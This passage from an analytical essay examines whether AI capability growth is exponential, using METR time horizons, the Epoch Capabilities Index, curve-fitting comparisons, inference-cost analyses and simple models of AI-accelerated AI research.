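The other two rows cover the same period with largely the same models, so most of the difference comes from the tasks. METR expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks. The estimated time horizon for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214, which made the trend line steeper. METR describes the result as 20% more rapid progress. This matches the drop of about 20% in doubling time, but the yearly growth factor rose by half.

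METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, according to a report in The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also writes that the original chart showed a doubling about every four months, but the original figure, from March 2025, was seven months. Four months is closer to the later trend since 2023.

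Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR's human completion times were all double their true values, every horizon would be doubled too, but the growth rate from one model to the next would be the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with various assumptions about the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

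Timing errors wouldn't cancel out if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. Those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### The ceiling at about 16 hours

The 50% horizons have grown longer, and so have their uncertainty intervals:

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
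| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | – |

The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in the fit that had raised recent horizons by up to about a fifth. Cotra (2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval's upper bound is 12 times its lower bound, a difference equal to about 16 months of growth at the rate since 2023. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal's account of the November update and is based on the new tasks.

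In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and the set has few of these. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR has human timings for only 5 of those 31 tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran the later Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

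With so few long tasks, a handful can change a model's measured horizon. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did very well on a few public research tasks. Errors in the estimated task lengths also affect the result. About 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length, and the longest are the most likely to be too high. METR's rough correction for this lowers the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

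*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how hard it is to measure a model's capability when some of the tasks are too easy for it. The study estimates how well Astra performs without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the curve no longer fitted well. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. The estimate therefore depends partly on these assumed failures.

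### Building the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling of any single test by combining many. It uses a formula from item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for educational testing:

expected score = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains that an AI system whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. METR's curve has the same form, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

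An invented example shows how this works. Rearranging the formula gives

a × (θ − b) = ln(score / (1 − score))

Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks. On the easy one, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 88%. The right-hand side is 0 for X and about 2 for Y, so Y is about 2 units more capable. On the hard one, Y scores 12% and model Z scores 50%, so Z is about 2 units above Y. That puts Z about 4 units above X, although X and Z have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark results.

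The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Zero has no special meaning, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. GPT-6 Astra previously led with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. The order changes with the subject, as Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 170 on a mathematics version of the index, but its 164 on software was below Fable 5.1's 167.

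A high score on the index doesn't guarantee good results on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of the index. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single score with four. By its estimates, models have passed every human reference group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead on "fluid intelligence".

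In November 2026, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model. A Bayesian fit produces many sets of plausible values for the models' capabilities, rather than one best value for each. If model A is ahead of model B in 3,400 of 4,000 such sets, the probability that A is more capable is 85%. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) cites these direct comparisons and better-justified uncertainty as the reasons for the change.

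The new version has a weakness in how it handles perfect scores. Under the formula, only an infinitely capable model would score exactly 100%, so the fit replaces a perfect score with a slightly lower one. With a slope of 1, a replacement score of 99% places the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% places it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement score affects the results.

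### The same models on four scales

Suppose a developer releases one model a year, each with four times the time horizon of the last, which is close to METR's long-run trend. At 5 ECI points per doubling, each model scores 10 points higher than the last. The last column gives scores on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 per point.

| Year | Time horizon | Log₂ of hours | ECI | Benchmark score |
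|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | −2 | 130 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 hour | 0 | 140 | 12% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 | 150 | 50% |
| 3 | 16 hours | 4 | 160 | 88% |
| 4 | 64 hours | 6 | 170 | 98% |

All four columns describe the same models, but the trend depends on the scale. Progress measured in hours is speeding up, with a gain of 12 hours in year 3 and 48 in year 4. The logarithmic scale and the ECI each show the same gain every year. Progress on the benchmark seems to have nearly stopped, with a gain of 38 percentage points in year 3 and 10 in year 4.

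A straight line on the ECI is therefore not evidence against exponential growth in task length. Plotting 2^(ECI/5) instead turns the same line into an exponential. The odds of success on the benchmarks (the score divided by the share of failures) also grow exponentially, multiplying by 7.4 every year.

### Whether capability has natural units

On a sceptical view, none of these columns is the true one, because general capability has no natural units. Tests can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better without further assumptions. Epoch AI intends a rise from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equality comes from applying the same S-shaped formula to every benchmark, and a different formula could keep the models in the same order while stretching some gaps and shrinking others. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*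 (2025) makes the related point that in item response theory, the chosen statistical model defines ability, which is not the same as measured accuracy.

Although hours have a true zero and 4 hours is twice 2, treating them as amounts of capability has strange consequences. The horizon grew from about 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If hours were amounts of capability, those months would have added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. The exponential growth may also reflect how human completion times rise with difficulty more than how models improve. If a slightly harder problem takes a person several times as long, steady improvement at solving harder problems will produce exponential growth in hours.

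Even equal steps in log hours aren't equally difficult for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with log task length. Difficulty hardly rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

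The reply is that we can measure things people care about without a unit of capability. Task length, computing cost and money have units that exist outside any AI test. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour, an attempt by a model costs $20, and checking the result takes the expert one hour. Giving the model an 8-hour task at even odds saves, on average,

0.5 × $800 − $20 − $100 = $280

For a 16-hour task with the same odds and costs, the saving is $680. Doubling the horizon has a definite value in this example, whether or not the model is "twice as capable". The price of reaching a fixed test score is also measured in money, and Roodman and Bye found that it was falling 13-fold a year.

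I find the reply convincing for claims about particular kinds of work, but not for claims about capability in general. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear, automatically checked answers. The people it times are also new to the material, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the project. METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, although newer models came closer to METR's standard than those of a year earlier.

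*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with data on real work inside two AI companies. The METR-style horizons, estimated from ECI scores, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed constant, horizons on real work would double at the same rate as the benchmark's and lag it by just under two years, assuming growth continued at the rate since 2023. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, METR's doubling time applies only to tasks like METR's, and the growth rate for real work has to be estimated separately.

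## Testing whether capability growth is exponential

Many different curves can fit a short record of past scores, so a good fit is weak evidence that growth is exponential. A stricter test is to fit rival curves to early models and see which one best predicts later models. It has five steps:

1. Choose the scale, such as the time horizon or the ECI.
2. Choose which models count, for example only those that set a record when they came out.
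3. Fit each candidate curve to the models released before a cutoff date.
4. Measure how far each curve misses the models released afterwards.
5. Leave out one model at a time and check whether the same curve still wins.

### A worked example with 18 models

In the ECI scores that Epoch AI used for its September 2026 trend, 18 models set a new record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The curves are fitted to the 14 models released by the end of 2025 and tested on the four released after that. The error in the table is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores.

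| Curve | Fitted to | Prediction for Claude Fable 5 (actual score 162.5) | Error over the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | All 14 models | 159.5 | 2.7 points |
| Quadratic, which can bend | All 14 models | 167.6 | 3.6 points |
| Straight line | The nine since reasoning models appeared | 160.7 | 1.8 points |
| Straight line | 13 models, without GPT-4 | 163.2 | 0.9 points |

With only one cutoff and four test models, a single early data point, GPT-4, can decide which fit predicts best. In the first three rows, the line through reasoning models does, which suggests that progress sped up once and then stayed steady. Without GPT-4, a single line through the other 13 models predicts even better, and a quadratic fitted to those 13 would bend downward instead of upward. GPT-4 has so much influence because almost a year passed before another model beat its score.

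### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a much fuller version of this test on four measures of capability: the ECI, the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a measure from WeirdML V2. This last benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the measure, t is time in years and the other letters are fitted constants. The last column shows what each curve means when y is the logarithm of the time horizon.

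| Curve | Formula | Growth of the time horizon in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Exponential |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Two exponentials, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | Exponential, with at most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slightly faster than exponential |
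| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Faster than exponential |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Faster than exponential |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Double exponential |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI allowed the smooth curves to bend only upward, and none of the eight flattens out at a ceiling. So the study can detect acceleration, but it doesn't test for an S-curve.

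For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted the curves to models up to June 2024 and tested their predictions on later models. It then repeated the process, adding one observation to the fitting data each time, until the data ran out. Before comparing the curves, it chose the average error over the next six months as its main measure. It also checked the error for the next model alone and over three, nine and twelve months.

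The choice of models can bias such a test. If developers start releasing small upgrades more often, the recent part of the record contains more points and can look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways:

- only models that set a record
- only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- daily values on straight lines drawn between the records

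The main conclusions were the same each time. Epoch AI also reran the analysis leaving out single models or blocks of a tenth of the daily data. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns.

Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved 2 to 3 times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so the study shows that progress accelerated but not whether it is still accelerating.

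WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fit its scores best. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

### The slopes before and after the break

Using the September 2026 data, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models gain 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning one, which equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

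The names of the two groups are slightly misleading, because the split mostly separates older models from newer ones. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model, and the groups overlap for less than six months. Developers also changed several things at about the same time, including using more reinforcement learning (RL) and having models write out more reasoning before they answered, so the fit can't show which change mattered.

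An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that ECI growth rose by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out in September, and that METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The April date doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause, because the analysis used lines that meet at the break, which can't represent a sudden jump. If the two lines from the September data are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, so a jump in September could make a joined line bend months too early.

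The slopes also depend on the starting date. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports slopes of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. It uses scores going back to December 2021 and describes those from before 2023 as very uncertain.

In its September fit, Epoch AI projected a trend of about 168 points for November 2026, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 175 for the next record model. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, close to the top of the range. This is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, since the trend would have reached only about 161 by mid-November if growth had returned to the non-reasoning rate in January. But one high score doesn't establish a new acceleration, particularly because Epoch AI changed its method for calculating the index in early November.

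### What "exponential" means for each measure

Epoch AI's best-fitting curve for the logarithm of the time horizon consists of two straight lines, the second steeper than the first. This fit means that task length grew exponentially at one rate and then at a higher one. Doubling or tripling the slope cuts the doubling time to a half or a third.

If 5 ECI points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 14 points a year doubles the horizon about every 4.3 months, and a gain of 6 points a year doubles it every ten months. A straight line on the ECI, the mathematics index or the WeirdML index means that models' odds of success grow by a constant factor each year. None of these lines shows that capability itself grows exponentially, because capability has no natural unit, as the previous section explained.

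The definition of the time horizon can also change which curve fits best. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success rate with the success rate of METR's human testers. With that definition, a faster-than-exponential curve fits the data better. People also fail more often on long tasks, so the success rate a model has to reach falls as tasks get longer. A model that matched people at every length would have an infinite horizon, so the measured horizon can grow extremely fast as models approach human reliability.

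Measurement errors can also make growth appear to accelerate if they inflate only the newest models' results. METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent time horizons more than earlier ones. If the latest horizon is 25% too high, the error equals about a third of a doubling. With horizons doubling every 4.3 months, that would raise the growth rate measured over two years by about 6%.

### An S-curve that has not yet flattened

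Every exponential trend in the real world must end, so growth may be following an S-curve. Before it bends, an S-curve is almost impossible to distinguish from an exponential. At a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it started on. At the bend, which comes at half its ceiling, it is 50% below, or one doubling behind. With an initial doubling time of 4.3 months, the curve takes about 14 months to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half. METR's uncertainty for recent models is far wider than either gap.

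Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that capability growth had already passed its inflection point, where it begins to slow. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but found an inflection point only far in the future.

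The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the unit is square minutes, the only one that fits the data, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. But the comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its curve using logarithms, which give equal weight to equal ratios. When errors are measured in minutes, the newest models dominate the fit. Predicting 20 seconds instead of 2 for GPT-2 is a tenfold mistake that adds only 18 seconds of error, while a 10% mistake for GPT-5 adds about 14 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that they measured errors on the same models they used for fitting.

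Their S-curve implied a ceiling that models soon exceeded. An S-curve bends at half its ceiling, and GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed bend with a horizon of about 2.3 hours, so the ceiling should be below roughly 4.6 hours. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5 scores 3.6 hours, which would put the ceiling at about 7 hours. METR then measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Globaia reports a longest horizon of roughly 17 hours by April 2026, though METR considers results above 16 hours less reliable. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also notes that the next model released after the analysis scored far above the curve.

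Ge and colleagues proposed a second version that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The product may look exponential for a while because one curve can rise as the other flattens. They dated the bend in the base-model curve to November 2024 and projected a bend in the reasoning curve in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens.

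At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon of 2.3 hours would have grown to about 7 hours by July 2026. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a work week is much longer, although it comes from a different set of tasks. Those particular fits now look wrong, but the general idea could still be right if the curves bend later or a third S-curve follows. The conference version, *Position*, has the firmer subtitle *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* but still says it isn't meant as a rigorous forecast.

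When there is no good theory of when growth will slow, Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that a trend has about an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. A trend that has lasted seven years then has a 22% chance, or 2/(7 + 2), of changing within the next two. The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. If the current trend began with reasoning models in September 2024, the chance of a change within two years is nearly half.

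### A one-time lift from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) may have sped up progress only while developers were scaling it up from a low level. At first they could multiply RL compute many times without adding much to their total training costs. Once RL takes up a large share of training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that the time horizon has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with roughly threefold before, and predicts that it will return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, models would still have horizons about ten times as long as they would have had at the old rate. That gap would remain after the slowdown but stop growing.

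According to comments on the post, METR's 80% horizon seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as developers scaled up RL, and return to its earlier slope after o3, but from a higher level. The 50% horizon showed no such slowdown. Noise in METR's fitted curves can make the two horizons diverge, so this is only weak evidence that growth sped up temporarily.

Scores since then don't show the predicted slowdown. METR's update of November 2026 gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, and the ECI has stayed on its faster trend. Cotra forecast 2026 progress in January and found within weeks that the software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. A slowdown in 2027 would still fit the theory. The best evidence for or against the theory would be how developers split their compute between pretraining and RL, which they rarely disclose.

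### Rising spending per task

Models now use far more compute per task than they did before reasoning models were introduced. *The Price of Progress* finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required models that cost more to run. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that using more compute per task has driven much of the recent growth in capability. If so, growth should slow when a model's work starts to cost as much as a person's.

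Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model's costs can rise. The model may be doing larger tasks, or it may be using more compute relative to the size of the task. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour, and a model completes a one-hour task for $3. If a later model completes a four-hour task for $12, the cost has quadrupled but is still 3% of what the person would charge. If the later model needs $48, the cost rises to 12% of the person's. Two more steps like that would take it to 192%, so progress of this kind couldn't continue for long.

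Redwood Research also analyzed costs on METR's tasks. For tasks near each model's 50% horizon, successful attempts cost about 3% as much as human work, and this share hadn't risen from one leading model to the next. Redwood then counted an attempt as a success only if it also stayed below a cost limit, which hardly slowed the trend. The time horizon since 2024 doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether there was no limit or a limit between a quarter and 1/32 of the human cost.

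The same analysis explains why Ord found rising hourly costs. Ord divided the spending limit a model needed to reach its full horizon by the length of that horizon. But a model's horizon also depends on its successes at much longer tasks, which need a larger budget. For GPT-5, Ord's method requires a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, while the model's successful attempts at tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29.

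The analysis is limited because it estimates costs from token counts and list prices, and because its main result covers only successful attempts, which may cost less than failed ones. Including failed attempts raised the costs of some reasoning models but didn't produce an upward trend.

Ord's analysis also covered only models that were the best when they came out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that it therefore misses the rapid fall in the price of a given capability. A high price at release would delay widespread use only briefly.

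Rising spending therefore doesn't seem to explain the trend on METR's tasks, though it may explain some individual achievements. Redwood Research suspects that models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad partly by using much more compute relative to the cost of human work.

### Gains on work that computers can check

RL works best when software can grade each attempt, as it can for much of programming and mathematics. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study mostly test those subjects, which developers have targeted. Progress on work that needs human judgement may not have sped up as much.

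WeirdML supports a narrower version of this explanation. It showed no acceleration even though software can score its tasks too, so easy checking alone was not enough to produce one. WeirdML also limits attempts and tools in unusual ways, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained models with RL. The speed-up may therefore depend on how closely a test resembles that training. However, WeirdML lacks early data, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

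METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. METR had less detailed and less reliable data for many of these areas than for software. Measuring a general acceleration requires results from before 2024 on the same kinds of work, and few exist.

### Why growth might be exponential

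One possible mechanism starts from the many steps in a long task. If a model has the same chance p of making a fatal mistake at each step, it completes n steps with probability (1 − p)^n. The 50% horizon is the number of steps at which this equals one half:

| Success rate per step | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.75% | 277 |

Each halving of the failure rate doubles the length of task a model can complete, even though the gain in accuracy gets smaller each time. Ge and colleagues cite research that finds the same effect when models carry out long plans. If developers cut the failure rate by the same percentage each year, task length grows exponentially. This mathematical model is simple and doesn't account for real agents' ability to notice and correct their mistakes.

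Growth in compute and data could explain why failures would fall at a constant rate. If the time horizon follows a power law in effective compute, and effective compute grows 12.5-fold a year, as assumed earlier, then METR's long-run trend of 3.6 times a year implies that the horizon grows roughly with the square root of effective compute. In that case, if growth in training compute slowed from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the horizon would double about every nine months instead of every 6.5.

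*From AGI to ASI* points out that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth or something in between. Compute, revenue and task length have all grown steadily over the same years, so their rising together is weak evidence that growth in one causes growth in another.

Another possibility is that developers fix the most common failures first. If each new model has 30% fewer failures than the last, the horizon grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43, with each release. With three releases a year, it would grow 2.9-fold annually. On this theory, the trend could have sped up in 2024 because RL gave developers a systematic way to fix any failure that software can detect.

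A series of S-curves can also add up to roughly exponential growth. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of airspeed records, which kept rising as jets replaced propellers, then stopped when no one paid for a faster successor to the last technology. If AI progress works this way, continued growth depends on new methods arriving before the current ones level off, and the past trend alone can't show whether they will.

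### Data that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be partly true, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | About 14 more ECI points a year, and equal gains in log time horizon | New models and longer tasks |
| S-curve in task length | Doublings of the horizon take longer and longer | Tasks well above the current horizon |
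| One-time lift from RL | ECI growth falls back towards 6 points a year | Pretraining and RL compute for each model |
| Rising spending | Progress slows sharply under a fixed limit relative to human cost | Cost of every attempt, including failures |
| Gains only on checkable work | No speed-up on work that people have to judge | The same judged tasks given to old and new models |

A change in growth rate takes time to show up. If ECI growth fell from 14 to 6 points a year, the new trend would be about 4 points below the old one after six months. A single record model can fall that far below the line by chance. After a year the difference would be about 8 points, which would be hard to miss.

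The time horizon needs better measurements. After a year, a horizon that doubles every four months would be only 2.4 times as long as one that doubles every seven months. That difference is much smaller than METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, so adding tasks that take people weeks, and timing people on them, would help more than measuring another year of models on the old tasks.

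## Judging whether progress speeds itself up

Capability scores have risen faster since 2024, but this doesn't show that AI progress speeds itself up, because developers can also speed it up by spending more. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and staff to build still better models. This loop depends on chip factories and construction, and the largest training runs can't grow faster than the supply of chips for long.

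AI can also speed up the research that improves AI. Software can improve without new data centres, so this loop could run much faster than the one through revenue. If each improvement arrived sooner than the last, even with a fixed stock of chips, researchers would call it a software intelligence explosion.

A useful check is whether capability growth speeds up while training compute and staff keep growing at their old rates. If it does, research has become more productive. This check can rule out faster growth in investment as the cause, but it can't prove that AI caused the speedup, because people may have had a good idea themselves.

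### A model of the loop

The usual model has one equation:

growth rate of A = k × E / A^(1/r)

A is the gain from software progress since a base year, E is research effort, k is a constant and r is the returns to research. Dividing by A^(1/r) represents ideas getting harder to find. Each time A doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort, so a higher r means less extra effort is needed.

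If people do the research and developers raise E by a constant factor each year, A eventually grows exponentially. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. When r is 1.2, doubling A raises the effort needed 1.78-fold but doubles the effort available, so the next doubling takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. When r is 0.7, the effort needed rises 2.69-fold, so the next doubling takes 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

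Small differences in r add up. If the first doubling takes four months, the model gives:

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 months | 18 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.5 months | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 month | 1.1 years |

With r at 1.2, the equation reaches infinity after about 37 months. Real progress would reach some limit first, so the model is more useful for judging whether progress speeds up than for predicting where it ends.

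When AI first takes over research tasks, E jumps and progress speeds up for any value of r. The value of r then determines whether the speed-up grows or fades, so a burst of faster progress doesn't prove that r is above 1.

### Estimates on both sides of 1

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

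This follows from the model because, if A has been growing at a steady rate, effort must have grown just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. In that case, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort, where each growth rate is the logarithm of the yearly factor. For example, if efficiency (A) triples each year while effort grows 2.5-fold, r is 1.099/0.916, or 1.2.

Both inputs to this calculation are uncertain, and plausible values put r well below or well above 1:

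| Yearly software progress | r if inputs grow 2.5-fold a year | r if inputs grow fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 3-fold | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| 10-fold | 2.51 | 1.66 |

In Ho's essay for Epoch AI, published estimates of r also lie on both sides of 1, with wide ranges. Ho reports that Daniel Eth and Davidson object that the estimates are based on software progress of only 3-fold a year, which they consider too low. Using 10-fold instead roughly doubles r. But 10-fold progress is plausible mainly for the period when reasoning models arrived, so an r based on it may be too high for later years.

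### Experiments need compute

AI researchers can't improve software by thinking alone, because they have to test their ideas by training models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), labour and compute for experiments count equally, so research output is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

Ten times as much labour with the same chips then produces only 3.2 times as much research.

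This makes an explosion harder to reach. If A doubles while compute for experiments stays fixed, labour doubles but total effort rises only 1.41-fold. With r at 1.2, keeping up the pace would require 1.78 times the effort, so the next doubling takes 1.26 times as long, instead of the 0.89 times it would take if total effort had also doubled. Under this assumption, r must exceed 2 for progress to speed up.

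Better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If each doubling of A also let researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the threshold would fall back to 1. That seems realistic for ideas that a small model can test, but less so for ideas that need a run close to the largest current size, because developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to shrink their biggest tests. The threshold therefore probably lies between 1 and 2, which covers much of the range of the estimates.

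Even the square-root formula may overstate the effect of adding labour, since it implies that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Ho finds the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive, but considers the evidence shaky and thinks automated researchers might find ways around the bottleneck.

Adding researchers can also bring diminishing returns. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up, coordinating and recombining work could hold back even millions of virtual researchers. Cotra's essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests that this may matter less for long projects, because people already split months of work into pieces. But splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who don't know the whole might alone take two months.

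### Algorithms that pay only at scale

Some improvements, such as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, save more compute in larger training runs, so their gains could stop growing when compute does. Estimates of r that include those gains would then be too high to use in judging whether an explosion could happen on fixed hardware.

Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A new method cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.1 at the scale where researchers discover it, and by a factor of 4 in a run 1,000 times larger. Using the second figure would credit the researchers with a gain that came mostly from buying more chips.

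Davidson replied in November 2026 that AI companies probably don't measure progress over such a wide range of compute. They are more likely to compare this year's methods with last year's. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and that matching the second with 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP. The measured gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company would run its 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP and find how much compute the 2025 methods need to match that result. If they need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

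Davidson concludes that scale dependence is probably not a significant drag. But with these numbers, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by 24%. An r of 2 would fall to 1.5 and stay above the basic threshold, but an r of 1.2 would fall below it, to 0.91. The correction is much larger for estimates that compare methods a decade apart. Davidson proposes that companies publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale, which could settle much of this.

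### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from one company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

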